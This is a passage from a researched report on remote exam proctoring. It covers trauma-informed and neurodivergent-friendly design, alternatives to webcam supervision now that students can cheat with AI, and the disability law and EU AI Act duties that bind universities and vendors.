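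If proctoring software ignored movement for everybody, some disabled students would also no longer have to explain their condition to professors. A student with a tic disorder, quoted in The Phoenix News' *Proctorio Polices Students*, had to tell their professors about the tics, and warn them to expect flags, every time a class used Proctorio.

Ammari describes trauma-informed design as an extension of universal design, which builds access in from the start. The usual example is the dropped kerb, which cities introduced for wheelchair users but which also helps people with pushchairs. Some students would still need individual arrangements, such as a human reader or double time.

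Students' needs can also conflict. The blind student in Kwapisz and colleagues' interviews wanted to be able to hear her proctor. Misophonia, which Ammari studies, is a strong and often involuntary reaction to everyday sounds such as chewing or typing, so a student who has it might find a proctor's keyboard unbearable. The exam would have to let each student choose whether to hear the proctor.

### Safety: movement, breaks and somebody to call

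The simplest change would be to stop flagging gaze and movement. The University of British Columbia tried Proctorio in four online courses in 2018. For *Technology Evaluation Report*, Englund (2018) interviewed the four instructors and surveyed 88 students. The instructors often saw very high suspicion levels, sometimes for most of the class. When they watched the recordings, they found students shifting in their chairs, or "fidgeting not cheating", and no instructor found evidence of cheating.

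*Test Proctoring Software* (Gasell, 2023) advises instructors at the University of Colorado Denver to use as few settings as possible and to review all the footage before assuming anyone cheated.

In the Twente experiment, Proctorio's default settings counted head and eye movement and still caught nobody, so ignoring movement would not have let more cheats through. Researchers could test on a larger scale whether fewer flags mean more missed cheating by running the same staged recordings through the software with the movement metric on and off.

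Breaks raise a harder security problem, because a student can look things up while away. One solution is to divide the exam into 20-minute blocks with a break after each. Students on a break would not have seen the next questions and could not return to earlier ones. If a student had to leave mid-block, the software could hide the questions and replace any unanswered ones with others of similar difficulty. This design would require a larger question bank and would frustrate students who like to skip a hard question and come back to it. Only three of the sixteen students in the University of Washington study by Kwapisz and colleagues listed breaks among their accommodations. No trial seems to have measured how breaks for everyone affect anxiety or cheating in a proctored exam.

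Students also need to be able to reach somebody during the exam, but this doesn't require one proctor per student. If 200 students sit a two-hour exam and one in ten calls for help once, for three minutes on average, there will be 20 calls totaling an hour. If the calls come at random times and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three minutes with one person answering and 12 seconds with two. Waits would be longer at the start, when most technical problems occur.

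Students disagree about whether they want to see this person, so an exam page could show a name and a help button and let the student choose whether to turn on video. The button would at least have let the veteran ask to change her wet diaper, although no study has tested how such a button affects anxiety.

Kwapisz and colleagues also propose building calming routines, such as meditation, into the exam software. One participant worried that closing their eyes to visualise an answer would look suspicious, and a calming routine would encourage them to close their eyes. The researchers cite evidence that meditation reduces test anxiety in college students, but they say its effect within a proctored exam still needs research. The routine shouldn't use up exam time, and it should be optional, because an anxious student may otherwise feel they have to look calm on camera as well.

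### Transparency: a clear notice and a practice run

Students often don't know what the system records. One PhD student told Kwapisz and colleagues that staff had said the cameras would be on and people would be watching, but not who would be watching or whether they were saving the video. Another wanted to know whether anyone was watching live, because an undisclosed viewer might have some other purpose.

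The researchers suggest a "privacy nutrition label", a short standard summary like the one on a food packet, and a signal that works like the red light on a camera. The signal must also work for blind students. For an imaginary exam, the label might look like this:

| What students want to know | Answer |
|---|---|
| What do you record? | Webcam and screen, but no sound |
| Is anyone watching live? | No, but a member of staff answers calls for help |
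| What does the software mark? | A second face, another program, time out of view |
| What does it ignore? | Where you look, rocking, fidgeting |
| Who can see the recording? | Two named reviewers, and your instructor if they have a question |
| How long do you keep it? | Until 30 days after the results |
| When will I hear from you? | By 14 June, and only if we have a question |

The last line matters most for students who dread rejection, because they learn from it when they can stop waiting. Honest students need to know what the software ignores, and the label lists this without revealing exact thresholds that might help cheats.

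The evidence that explanations help is modest. Most students in Pokorny and colleagues' survey felt no different after a general explanation of the proctoring. It might help more to tell students exactly what the software flags. In the UBC pilot, a few students avoided permitted materials because they feared being flagged, and a clear notice could fix this.

Englund also recommends a practice exam. Its title should make clear that students don't have to study for it, and instructors should encourage them to try forbidden actions to see what happens. One instructor said that a real exam is "a lot more comforting if you've already succeeded once". *Online Proctoring with AI Causes Anxiety for Students*, a blog post by the proctoring company Rosalyn, describes a study of students' behaviour in proctored exams. The researchers concluded that familiarity with the technology can lessen anxiety.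 This is plausible, but they observed students and did not run a trial that gave only some of them a practice exam.

There is similar uncertainty about how the exam screen should look. In *Stress by Design*, Cherif, Chiossi and colleagues surveyed students and instructors about stress and the design of online exams. Surveys can identify what people find stressful, but testing whether a calmer screen reduces their stress would take an experiment.

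Kwapisz and colleagues also propose privacy from the start, which means deciding what not to collect before choosing a product. The University of Pittsburgh prohibits room panning and audio recording, and tells instructors to use Proctorio for larger exams, not quizzes. At Temple University, Nyanungo and Rients recommend an "ethic of minimal invasiveness". They suggest that instructors consider skipping the room scan, and say that those who keep it should never interrupt an exam to ask for another.

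### Choice: camera, test centre or campus room

Consent to the camera means little if students who refuse it fail the course. Englund recommends that instructors prepare a "Plan B" for students who opt out or can't get the software to work, and that someone invigilate this exam too, for fairness. UBC instructors also wanted the university to lend laptops and provide quiet rooms on campus, so that students wouldn't have to install Proctorio on their own computers or show their bedrooms.

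Students in *Exploring the Impact*, a study of online proctoring and how students see their courses, said they would still choose online proctored exams over classroom ones. Most of the UBC students surveyed also preferred online to in-person exams (67%, 90% and 86% in the three courses). But the question also offered online exams without Proctorio, so these figures don't show support for the software.

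The closest evidence on outcomes comes from the Belgian admission test, where remote and on-campus candidates did about equally well. But all candidates could choose between the two formats, so the results can't show how much having that choice helped.

The alternative also has to be practical. Some of UBC's rural students used to drive three hours each way to an exam site. If avoiding the camera requires a trip like that, many students will accept the camera but resent it. One instructor in the pilot saw a drop-out rate roughly 20% higher than usual and couldn't tell whether students had left because of technical trouble or because they had been planning to cheat. An opt-out form with an optional space for reasons might have shown why they left.

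*Hostile Learning Design and How to Avoid It*, published in January 2026 by the University of Saskatchewan's Gwenna Moss Centre for Teaching and Learning, defines hostile learning design as course rules or technology that unintentionally create barriers unrelated to what students should learn. One of its examples is proctoring that demands constant eye contact or a particular posture. The centre recommends proportionality, or matching the security to the actual risk. It also says that surveillance-based proctoring disproportionately flags neurodivergent learners, but it gives no figures.

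The UBC pilot offers some support for proportionality. In the course that used Proctorio for a midterm and a final exam, 79% of the students surveyed had a positive experience, compared with 50% and 34% in the two courses that used it only for quizzes. Perhaps students resent a long set-up for a short quiz. But only 14 students answered the survey in the first course, and the courses differed in many other ways.

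### Peers, collaboration and culture

Peer support is difficult to fit into an exam because students aren't allowed to talk to each other, but a student who has used the software could run the practice session beforehand and answer questions that others would be embarrassed to ask a lecturer.

Ammari's analysis of interviews with 16 people who have misophonia describes a woman who was banned from a closed Facebook support group. The one doctor who ran the group banned her for arguing that misophonia has psychological as well as auditory aspects. A proctoring company or university office moderating a group for anxious test-takers might be tempted to remove complaints in much the same way.

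Collaboration would mean involving disabled students when a university chooses its software and settings. Attention to culture would mean testing face detection on students with darker skin before the exam, and not asking them to buy a lamp. A participant in Kwapisz and colleagues' study compared proctoring to policing. This participant had often been one of the only Southeast Asian people in a mostly white room, and recognised the feeling of being tolerated but not accepted. Reviewers from a wider range of backgrounds might help, but this too needs testing.

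### When a flag needs an explanation

Ammari argues that being disbelieved is a harm in addition to the original distress. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for giving somebody less credibility than they deserve. One of Ammari's participants felt she had to bring research articles to conversations for people to take her misophonia seriously. The student with the screen magnifier had a similar experience with her first proctor.

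This suggests that a student taking a proctored exam should be able to explain what happened before anybody makes an accusation. The first message should go only to the student, describe the event in neutral terms, and avoid the word "suspicious". Englund suggests that Proctorio could show instructors how many moments in a recording may need review, instead of a suspicion level. One UBC instructor said that the suspicion level "gave me a fright" the first time.

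No study seems to have compared neutral and accusatory messages to students. The closest evidence comes from Duolingo's experiments, in which proctors rejected more of the fake alerts after the company tightened their instructions. Wording can therefore change what reviewers decide, at least in one company's tests.

### The same flag, handled in two ways

Suppose a student who survived an assault, and has never told the university about it, is taking an exam at home. Somebody shouts in the corridor. She bends out of the camera's view for 40 seconds to steady her breathing, and the software marks her as missing from the frame.

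In the usual version, a red warning to return to the camera appears. She spends the rest of the exam trying not to move. The instructor sees a high suspicion score before marking her answers and watches only the highlighted clip. Four days later she receives an email: "Our software detected suspicious behaviour in your exam. Please attend a meeting on Thursday to explain." It doesn't say what the software detected or who has watched the video. She now has to choose between telling her lecturer about the assault and letting him think she cheated.

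In the trauma-informed version, the student has already read on the exam page that she can leave the camera's view briefly. When she does, a grey message says that she is out of view and offers a pause and a button to call a named member of staff. The software still flags the 40 seconds. Her instructor marks the exam before the clip is reviewed, as the UBC instructors advised, because watching how a student worked can bias the marking. A trained reviewer who doesn't teach her then watches the clip and a few minutes on either side, finds nothing to ask about, and closes the flag. Nobody contacts her, and she knows from the notice that this means there was no concern.

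If the reviewer had a question, the message could read: "You were out of view for about 40 seconds at 10:35, which is allowed. You then changed three answers. Could you tell us how you worked them out? You can write or phone, and you can bring someone with you. You don't have to give any personal or medical details. Nobody has decided anything, and your mark stands for now."

This message is gentler, but it isn't necessarily easier on cheats, who can invent a reason for leaving the camera's view much more easily than they can explain three answers they don't understand. Asking for explanations might still disadvantage an honest student who panics, so students should have time to reply in writing. The extra review also costs money, and a university that can't afford it may not be able to use flags responsibly.

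Researchers could compare the two versions fairly cheaply by randomly assigning students in a large course to one of them for a low-stakes exam. They could measure the students' experience with Woldeab and Brothen's new questionnaire. They would also need to ask some volunteers to cheat, to find out whether the gentler version catches fewer of them.

### Do training and human review suffice?

Proctoring companies generally argue that their product already works for neurodivergent students, or that better-trained people will solve any problems. In *Building for Neurodiversity Starts Inside the Company*, Proctorio says its leadership team took a one-day course on neurodiversity in December 2025 and every employee then completed internal training. It is also setting up a group of diverse learners to help guide its products. The group could lead to real changes if Proctorio follows its advice,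 but the announcement describes no change to how the software flags movement or gaze.

Smarter Services' *Myths About Remote Proctoring* treats the idea that proctoring leads to unequal scrutiny of people with disabilities, anxiety or ADHD as a myth. Without published flag rates by diagnosis, neither the company nor its critics can establish whether the scrutiny is unequal.

Human review has a more basic limit because it usually happens after the exam. A reviewer can dismiss a flag for rocking, but by then the student may have spent two hours trying not to rock. Reviewers also make mistakes, as Duolingo's proctors did even with the stricter instructions. Training and review are worth having, but they work best alongside fewer flags and a clear notice.

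### Reform or abolition?

Some critics think no redesign is good enough. Student Government and the Senate of College Councils at the University of Texas at Austin called for a ban in their *Joint Resolution in Support of Abolishing the Use of Invasive Proctoring Software*. They argued that the software worsens inequalities of race, ability and income, violates privacy and increases stress. They also noted that the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had announced in February 2021 that it would stop using Proctorio.

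A student who can't bear a camera in their bedroom may get little comfort from a grey warning or a privacy label, because they are still being monitored. Reformers can address this only by offering a real alternative, which is why choice may be the most important of the six principles. A university that improves the notice but keeps the camera compulsory has not solved this student's main problem.

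In *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens*, based on a talk he gave in October 2025, Ian Linkletter, a librarian at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, argues more broadly that proctoring software isn't educational technology because it serves no teaching purpose. He says that calling it educational technology legitimises practices that nobody would otherwise accept in a classroom. Proctorio sued him in 2020 for linking to its videos in his criticism of the product, and the two sides settled in November 2025.

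His test of teaching purpose is too strict, since an invigilator in an exam hall doesn't teach anybody. His worry about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because a university that publishes careful guidance might use proctoring in more courses once staff feel comfortable with it. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happens. People disagree even within one university system: Gasell gives advice on using the software with less harm, while a University of Colorado blog post asks whether teachers who believe in harm reduction can defend using it at all.

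The strongest argument against abolishing remote proctoring concerns exams that have to be supervised. Miami University says that some accreditation and licensing programmes require proctored exams, and argues that other assessments are sometimes not secure enough, for example in technical subjects. If such a programme banned remote proctoring, a student who can't travel might lose their only way to take the exam. This justifies keeping a remote option for some students, but not making everyone use it for weekly quizzes.

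Other universities have spent the money on changing their assessments. According to a summary in *Proctorio in the News*, the University of Michigan–Dearborn decided against remote proctoring and paid for instructional designers and staff training instead.

Reformers and abolitionists can still agree on some procedures. Linkletter's institute requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a Canadian government form, before its educational technology committee can approve a proctoring system. Staff have to examine bias and automated decisions and plan how to reduce the harms, which gives critics a chance to object before the institute buys the software.

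## Can an exam be kept honest without watching students at home?

A university that gives up webcams can supervise exams elsewhere or set work that shows what students know without supervision. AI has made unsupervised work much weaker evidence of learning. In August, an MIT committee reported that AI can give credible answers to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs and code (MIT, 2026). The committee advised against relying on AI detectors and called current lockdown browsers buggy and error-prone. For now, it considers supervised in-person exams the better choice in most cases, though it warned about their drawbacks.

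### When unsupervised exams seemed safe

A few years ago, the evidence for trusting unsupervised exams was fairly good. Chan and Ahn's *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (2023) found the correlation of 0.59 mentioned earlier between students' unsupervised online scores and their supervised ones. The students took supervised exams on campus in spring 2020 until the pandemic closed it, then unsupervised exams online, and the correlation was positive in every course. In semesters held entirely in person, scores from the first and second halves had a correlation of 0.74, which is roughly the most anyone could expect between online and supervised scores.

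Newton (2023) objected in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating* that such exams are inherently insecure. Online scores were also about 0.4 standard deviations higher than supervised ones. Chan and Ahn (2023) answered in *Reply to Newton* that instructors can correct high averages by moving grade boundaries, and that exams should be judged by whether the same students do well in both settings.

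That answer works only if the scores still rank students by how well they know the subject. If everyone gains 20 points by looking things up, an instructor can raise the grade boundaries to match, but no boundary will separate students who know the subject from those who don't if AI gives everyone 95. Chan and Ahn thought that cheating might have done little for weak students, because a textbook or search engine is of limited use to someone who doesn't understand the material. A student can now copy a question into a chatbot without understanding it. Iowa State University's press release, *Researchers find little evidence of cheating with online, unsupervised exams* (2023), noted that ChatGPT wasn't available when the researchers collected their data.

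*Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023) reports that students in a physics course averaged 83% on nine online exams and 54% on two supervised campus exams. On problems that appeared both online and in the final exam, their average fell from 90% to 51%. Students reported using the internet more than AI, and the researchers could find answers to nine of ten questions from one exam on Chegg, a homework-help site, in about a minute each.

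In a more recent case, in spring 2026, the Brown University economist Roberto Serrano gave his class a closed-book midterm to take home, with eleven hours to complete a two-hour test. He then held a supervised final in person. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* analyses the scores of the 59 students who finished the course. They averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final, and the correlation between the two was only 0.06. Another 27 students dropped the course or skipped the final.

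Some commentators blamed test anxiety or a harder final. The researchers simulated classes with these effects and found that the correlation between the two exams should still have been about 0.4 to 0.7, as long as both reflected what each student knew. A final that tested largely different knowledge could also have removed the correlation, so we can't tell from the scores which students used AI, if any did. Universities are already cutting back on take-home exams. Princeton scheduled 168 take-home finals in spring 2025 and 49 a year later.

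### The options compared

Every alternative to remote proctoring is hard for some students. Most of the difficulties in this table are inferences from the research on anxiety, autism and ADHD described earlier, because no study appears to have compared the same neurodivergent students across all of these formats.

| Format | What it secures | Noise and light | Being judged | Time pressure | Travel and illness |
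|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam hall | Unaided work, if students have no devices | Often bad | Classmates and invigilators can see the student | Usually strict | One date, on campus |
| Small supervised room | The same | Better | Fewer people, but the invigilator is closer | Easy to relax | On campus, easier to reschedule |
| Test centre | The same, on controlled computers | Varies | Strangers and often cameras | Strict, but students may choose the slot | Sometimes a long journey |
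| Oral exam | Understanding, through follow-up questions | Usually low | Intense | Answers needed at once | Easy to reschedule |
| Open-resource task at home | Very little now | Student controls it | Low | Often low | No travel |
| Frequent short tests in class | Unaided work on small topics | Classroom noise | Mild but repeated | Short bursts | One absence costs little |
| Project with recorded drafts | A history of the work, but not proof of who did the thinking | Student controls it | Low until someone asks questions | Long deadlines, which need planning | Little travel |

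### Exam halls, small rooms and test centres

Most of the 18 neurodivergent undergraduates in a study at the University of the West of England described exams as a barrier. Chicken, Fogg-Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Amplifying the voices of neurodivergent students in relation to higher education assessment*, quote one who could be distracted by a neighbour's shoes or the sound of a clicking pen or a pencil on the table, and would then go blank. Another found that trying to remember everything made the stress worse. One had loved psychology but chose a degree in education because it had no exams. A return to exams could therefore change which subjects some students feel able to study. These were volunteers at one university, and one of them pointed out that some students do better in exams than in coursework.

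Chicken and colleagues recommend quieter rooms when exams are unavoidable. A small room would help a student distracted by noise, but it may not help one who fears being watched, because an invigilator with five students can look at each of them far more often than one with a hundred. In the Illinois experiment described earlier, a human proctor in a classroom lowered scores, and the drop seemed to be largest for anxious students.

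Holding an exam in person doesn't by itself secure it if students type on their own laptops. Handwritten exams avoid that problem, but Dartmouth's *Exams and Proctoring* explains that a timed, handwritten essay meant to test literary analysis also tests handwriting, recall, time management and fine motor control. University computers without internet access would remove the need for handwriting, and could keep spellcheckers and software that reads questions aloud.

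Flexible timing is harder to preserve. Two of the UWE students benefited from exams with a 24-hour window, which let one of them wait a few hours if they couldn't focus when the exam opened. Serrano's midterm had a similar window, so a format that helped these students is now one of the hardest to defend. A staffed room that stays open all day could preserve some of the flexibility if students booked their own start times and early and late starters got different questions. MIT's committee recommends more spaces for long exams and assignments, including rooms with no computers or with AI-free computers.

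Students can already book slots at test centres, and some universities use these centres for students who need a separate room, but the centres still monitor them. For students who live far away, the main drawback is the journey.

Illness can disrupt any exam with a fixed date. Dartmouth asks instructors to decide beforehand whether a student who falls ill and leaves can finish later. Allowing this requires a second set of questions, but if instructors refuse, a student whose condition flares up unpredictably may lose a term's work because of one exam.

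### Oral exams

An examiner can usually find out whether a student understands an answer by asking "why?" twice. MIT's committee suggests oral exams as one of the formats less vulnerable to AI, but warns that they need more staff. Giving 200 students a 15-minute oral exam each, with two examiners, takes 100 hours of staff time.

Oral exams could be the worst choice for some rejection-sensitive students, because an expert judges them face to face and even a neutral pause can look like disapproval. An autistic student may look away to listen or need longer to reply, which an examiner could mistake for uncertainty. Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at the University of Bristol with severe social anxiety, died in 2018 after struggling with her course's oral assessments. The courts later rejected the university's argument that it had no duty to adjust the assessments.

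Chicken and colleagues encountered a milder version of the problem in their own research. They had planned focus groups, but most of the students were reluctant to join, so the researchers offered individual online interviews instead. Five students preferred to answer in writing.

Speaking suits other students better. One UWE student with dyslexia said it was much easier to ask a tutor to rephrase something in person than by email. Examiners could help by sharing the topics in advance, allowing notes and silences, and letting students practise. One MIT instructor reported that AI coaches made students more willing to practise speaking as mediators, because they didn't have to do it in front of other people.

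Some UWE students wanted to choose between live and recorded presentations. A recording removes the audience, but the student could be reading a script written by AI. A few supervised written questions about the recording would restore some security without requiring a conversation.

### Open-resource tasks and frequent tests

Instructors used to make take-home exams harder to cheat on by asking students to apply ideas instead of repeating facts, but AI can now do both. Open-book exams still make sense in a supervised room without internet access, where notes would help students who struggle with recall. Chan and Ahn cite studies in which students did about as well with books as without them, so allowing notes doesn't necessarily inflate marks much.

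Frequent short tests make a student's grade depend less on any one of them. If an instructor gives ten tests and drops the two lowest marks, a student can miss two through illness without penalty, though a longer flare-up would still lower their mark. One UWE student found weekly quizzes combined with a portfolio "so much easier to deal with" because the work was regular and reinforced what they had just learned. But more tests also give anxious students more results to dread, and surprise quizzes would be a poor choice for another student, who said that even a small timetable change upset their whole week.

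Quizzes taken at home are no longer very secure. In *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025), scores on short knowledge checks had a correlation of 0.67 with supervised exam scores, compared with 0.93 for projects made of linked problems, on which students could use AI.

### Projects with recorded drafts

That last result suggests that a well-designed project can rank students much as an exam does, even when AI is allowed, but it doesn't prove that each student did the thinking. Hard-working students may do well on both, and a correlation for the whole class is weak evidence of whether any one student handed everything to a chatbot.

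To check individual work, MIT's committee suggests that students write in software that saves every version and submit the history with the finished piece. An instructor could then question an essay that appeared within minutes. However, a student could slowly retype an AI's text, and an honest student's history may look unusual. Someone with ADHD may write the whole essay the night before the deadline, and someone who dictates may add a page at a time. An instructor who expects steady progress could wrongly suspect these students, just as proctoring software can wrongly suspect students who don't sit still.

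AI detectors are a poor substitute for watching students. The committee warns that they may mistake neurodivergent students' writing for AI text. *What exam scores can and cannot prove* cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. A 2026 comparison of four detectors found few false positives, but its researchers advised against using detectors as the only evidence in serious cases.

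A short conversation about the project is probably the most useful check. It has the drawbacks of an oral exam on a smaller scale, but the student chose the topic and knows it well. Students at UWE were particularly motivated by projects on subjects they cared about, but they also wanted clear limits and help understanding the marking criteria. The researchers call this combination "bounded flexibility".

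### Students who rely on AI tools

Banning AI from all assessed work would take a useful aid from some disabled students. In *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, Morgan (2026) gives the example of a student with dyslexia or ADHD who understands the material but finds it exhausting to turn thoughts into a structured argument. AI can help this student organise ideas and check terminology. Morgan calls this "mediated authorship", in which the student supplies the thinking and the tool helps to express it. He adds that everyday programs such as Word now include generative AI, so a blanket ban could also prohibit legitimate support. Fear of an accusation, he says, may also lead disabled students to give up help they are entitled to.

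Research for England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), also found that AI tools can remove barriers for some disabled students (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, *Making AI work for students*, 2026). Neither source measures how many students depend on these tools or how much their marks improve.

Morgan's distinction is convincing when a course assesses knowledge of, say, cell biology. It is much harder to apply when the course assesses the ability to build an argument, because organising ideas is part of that skill. Instructors would have to decide whether they are marking knowledge or argument before they ban or allow a tool.

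### The dispute over returning to exams

In November 2026, the OfS urged universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage, reported that the regulator also recommended presentations and oral exams, and threatened to fine universities that fail to stop students misusing AI. Josh Fleming, the OfS's director of strategy, said AI detectors weren't reliable enough for disciplinary cases and preferred assessments in which cheating isn't possible.

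In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, said a return to in-person assessment was the "worst thing" universities could do and that such assessment was a poor test of students' skills. Universities UK, which represents universities, replied that many had already changed their assessments and that different subjects need different methods. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that the regulator's call for integrity doesn't mean scrapping coursework.

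The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. Fleming praised the University of Bath for holding some exams without AI and assuming students will use it in other work. The University of Sydney has a similar "two-lane" system. The two sides disagree mainly over how much of a degree should certify what graduates can do alone, and how much should certify what they can do with the tools they will have at work. Students in the OfS research wanted both. They were frustrated that universities couldn't tell human work from AI work, and they wanted to learn the AI skills employers expect.

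For students who struggle in exams, the weight of each lane matters as much as its design. A student who averages 50 in exams and 70 in coursework gets an overall mark of 64 if exams count for 30% of the degree. If exams count for 70%, the mark is 56, which is a whole degree class lower at most British universities. MIT's committee objects to weighting exams heavily for a different reason, which is that students would have less reason to put effort into long, difficult projects.

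### A worked choice for one course

For example, a nursing school teaching a course on medicines to 120 students could identify what it has to certify, then choose an assessment format for each part.

| What the school must certify | Format | Where it can be flexible |
|---|---|---|
| The student can calculate a dose without help | Supervised test in a small room, with a calculator | Start time, breaks, typing or handwriting |
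| The student can explain a medicine to a patient | Ten-minute conversation with an actor | Practice beforehand, a familiar assessor, a quiet room |
| The student can weigh evidence and plan care | Project, with AI allowed, followed by supervised questions about it | Topic, and whether to answer in speech or writing |

The school keeps the conversation, even though some students will find it frightening, because nurses have to talk to patients. It has no such reason to test dose calculations aloud. Nurses need to calculate accurately but rarely in 60 seconds, so the school allows an hour for a test that most students finish in 25 minutes, and fewer students need to ask for extra time. It offers the test on three dates a term with new numbers each time, and students only have to pass once, so a bad day or an illness doesn't decide the result.

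Students may all use AI for the project, so they don't have to disclose a disability to get help with structure or spelling. Afterwards, each student spends 20 minutes answering questions about their own work, such as how the plan would change if the patient had kidney disease. Students can write their answers in the same supervised room, which takes little more staff time than an ordinary test. The patient conversations take 40 hours with two assessors.

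Averaging the marks would undermine all this. If the project counts for 40%, the dose test for 40% and the conversation for 20%, a student who scores 95 on an AI-written project, 20 on the dose test and 30 in the conversation gets 52 overall. With a pass mark of 50, the school would certify someone who can't calculate a dose. It should therefore require a pass in each supervised part, including the conversation about the project.

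A student who can't travel to campus could take the dose test at a local hospital or college, with a staff member in the room. If no such place is within reach, the school could offer that one test at home with a live proctor and the gentler monitoring described earlier, and use no cameras for the rest of the course.

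## What does the law require of universities and vendors?

In the United States, disabled students can ask a university to change how it proctors an exam, but no federal law deals specifically with proctoring software. The European Union regulates the software, but the main duties don't start until December 2027. In both places, students without a recognised disability who find the camera distressing have few rights.

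### American disability law

Two federal laws cover nearly every US university. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 applies to public universities under Title II and to most private ones under Title III. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 applies to any institution that receives federal money. Both laws protect people with a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, and since 2008 Congress has required courts to interpret this definition broadly. Concentrating, thinking and learning all count as major life activities. A condition that comes and goes counts if it is limiting when active, and courts must ignore the benefit of medication. A student who has severe panic attacks a few times a term, or whose ADHD medication works well, can still qualify.

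The Section 504 regulations require a university to assess disabled students in the way that will "best ensure" that the result reflects their achievement in the course and not their impairment, unless the exam tests the impaired skill. The regulations refer to impaired "sensory, manual, or speaking skills", which fits a blind student better than one with ADHD or an anxiety disorder.

Neurodivergent students can rely on two broader duties. Universities have to make reasonable changes to their rules for disabled students, unless a change would fundamentally alter the course. They also can't impose a rule that tends to screen out disabled people unless the rule is necessary. Keeping still isn't part of chemistry, so if a student with ADHD challenged a ban on looking away during a chemistry exam, the university would have to explain why it needs the ban. That could be difficult because webcams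 measure gaze poorly.

Courts have sometimes expected more than a token adjustment. Stephanie Enyart, a law graduate with very low vision, wanted to take licensing tests on a computer with magnifying and screen-reading software. The National Conference of Bar Examiners offered her other aids, such as a human reader. In 2011, a federal appeals court upheld an order letting her use the software, because the other aids would not best ensure that the tests measured her knowledge.

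### Who has to act, and what students can ask for

A public university remains responsible under the ADA when it pays a company to run its exams, because the regulations also prohibit discrimination through contracts. Title III has a similar rule for private universities. An instructor who tells a disabled student to take a problem up with the vendor has therefore not met the university's obligations. Bodies that offer exams for admission or professional licences have their own duty to make them accessible. The law is less clear about companies that only supply the software, so the contract should say who passes approved accommodations to the proctor and who is responsible when the proctor ignores them.

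A disabled student could reasonably ask:

- to take the exam without video, with an invigilator in a campus room
- to leave the camera's view for the toilet, medication or a panic attack
- for the software or the reviewer to ignore gaze, movement or sound
- for a quiet room, extra time or a proctor who already knows about the accommodations

A university can offer an effective alternative to the accommodation a student requests, and it can refuse to leave a licensing exam unsupervised. It usually has no duty to adjust for a disability it doesn't know about, so students normally need to apply to the disability office before the exam. A student who discloses a tic disorder only after being flagged can still cite it to explain the recorded behavior, but may not be allowed to retake the exam.

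The California bar exam lawsuit described earlier tested some of these duties, but the judge's preliminary ruling did not settle whether the State Bar discriminated. No US court appears to have decided, after a full hearing, whether proctoring software discriminates against neurodivergent students.

### The web accessibility rule

In April 2024, the US Justice Department adopted a rule requiring the websites and apps of public bodies to meet WCAG 2.1 Level AA, a set of international guidelines on matters such as colour contrast, keyboard control and compatibility with screen readers. According to Campus Technology's *DOJ Extends Deadline for ADA Title II Compliance* (2026), the rule applies to public colleges, including the content of their learning systems. It also covers services that public bodies provide through other companies, as Jackson Lewis' *DOJ Extends Public Entities Compliance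 Deadline for ADA-Related Website Accessibility* (2026) explains, so a public university can't avoid it by using a vendor's exam page.

The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the first deadline, in April 2026, four days before it fell due. Public bodies serving 50,000 people or more now have until 26 April 2027. Smaller bodies and special districts have until 26 April 2028, according to CTAS's *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments* (2026). State universities will generally face the earlier date because the rule counts the state's population, not the number of students. The dates or the standard may still change, as Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA* (2026) reports that the department plans to review the requirements further.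 It advises public bodies and their contractors to keep preparing.

The rule should help a student whose screen reader can't get through a vendor's identity check. It does little for a student flagged for rocking, because WCAG covers how people use a page, not how software interprets their movements. The rule doesn't cover private universities, but the general duties under the ADA and Section 504 still apply to them.

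### Room scans and the Fourth Amendment

In February 2021, Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University in Ohio, learned on the morning of an online exam that he would have to scan his room. He objected that his bedroom contained confidential papers he didn't have time to put away. He did the scan, which took less than a minute, and later sued.

In August 2022, a federal judge ruled for the student in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University*. The judge held that the university's scan of his room violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. He accepted that the university had a legitimate interest in preventing cheating, but found that students have a strong expectation of privacy at home, that the university used scans inconsistently, and that it had other ways to protect its exams.

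One trial court made this decision, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow it. The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private universities, and the case was only about room scans. Still, a student at a public university who has been through trauma and dreads filming their bedroom can cite the decision without mentioning the trauma.

### Proctoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others that it calls high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces Annex III, the current list of high-risk uses, which includes AI systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" in education or vocational training. The list doesn't cover a person watching students over an ordinary video call, because no AI is doing the monitoring.

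Having a human make the final decision does not take a proctoring product off the high-risk list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation. Vendors often stress this human role, and a provider can claim an exemption if, for example, its system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares the ground for a human assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as behaviour. Software that gives each student a suspicion score very probably does this.

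The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, mainly because the technical standards companies need were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

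The duties fall on both the vendor and the university:

| Vendor | University |
|---|---|
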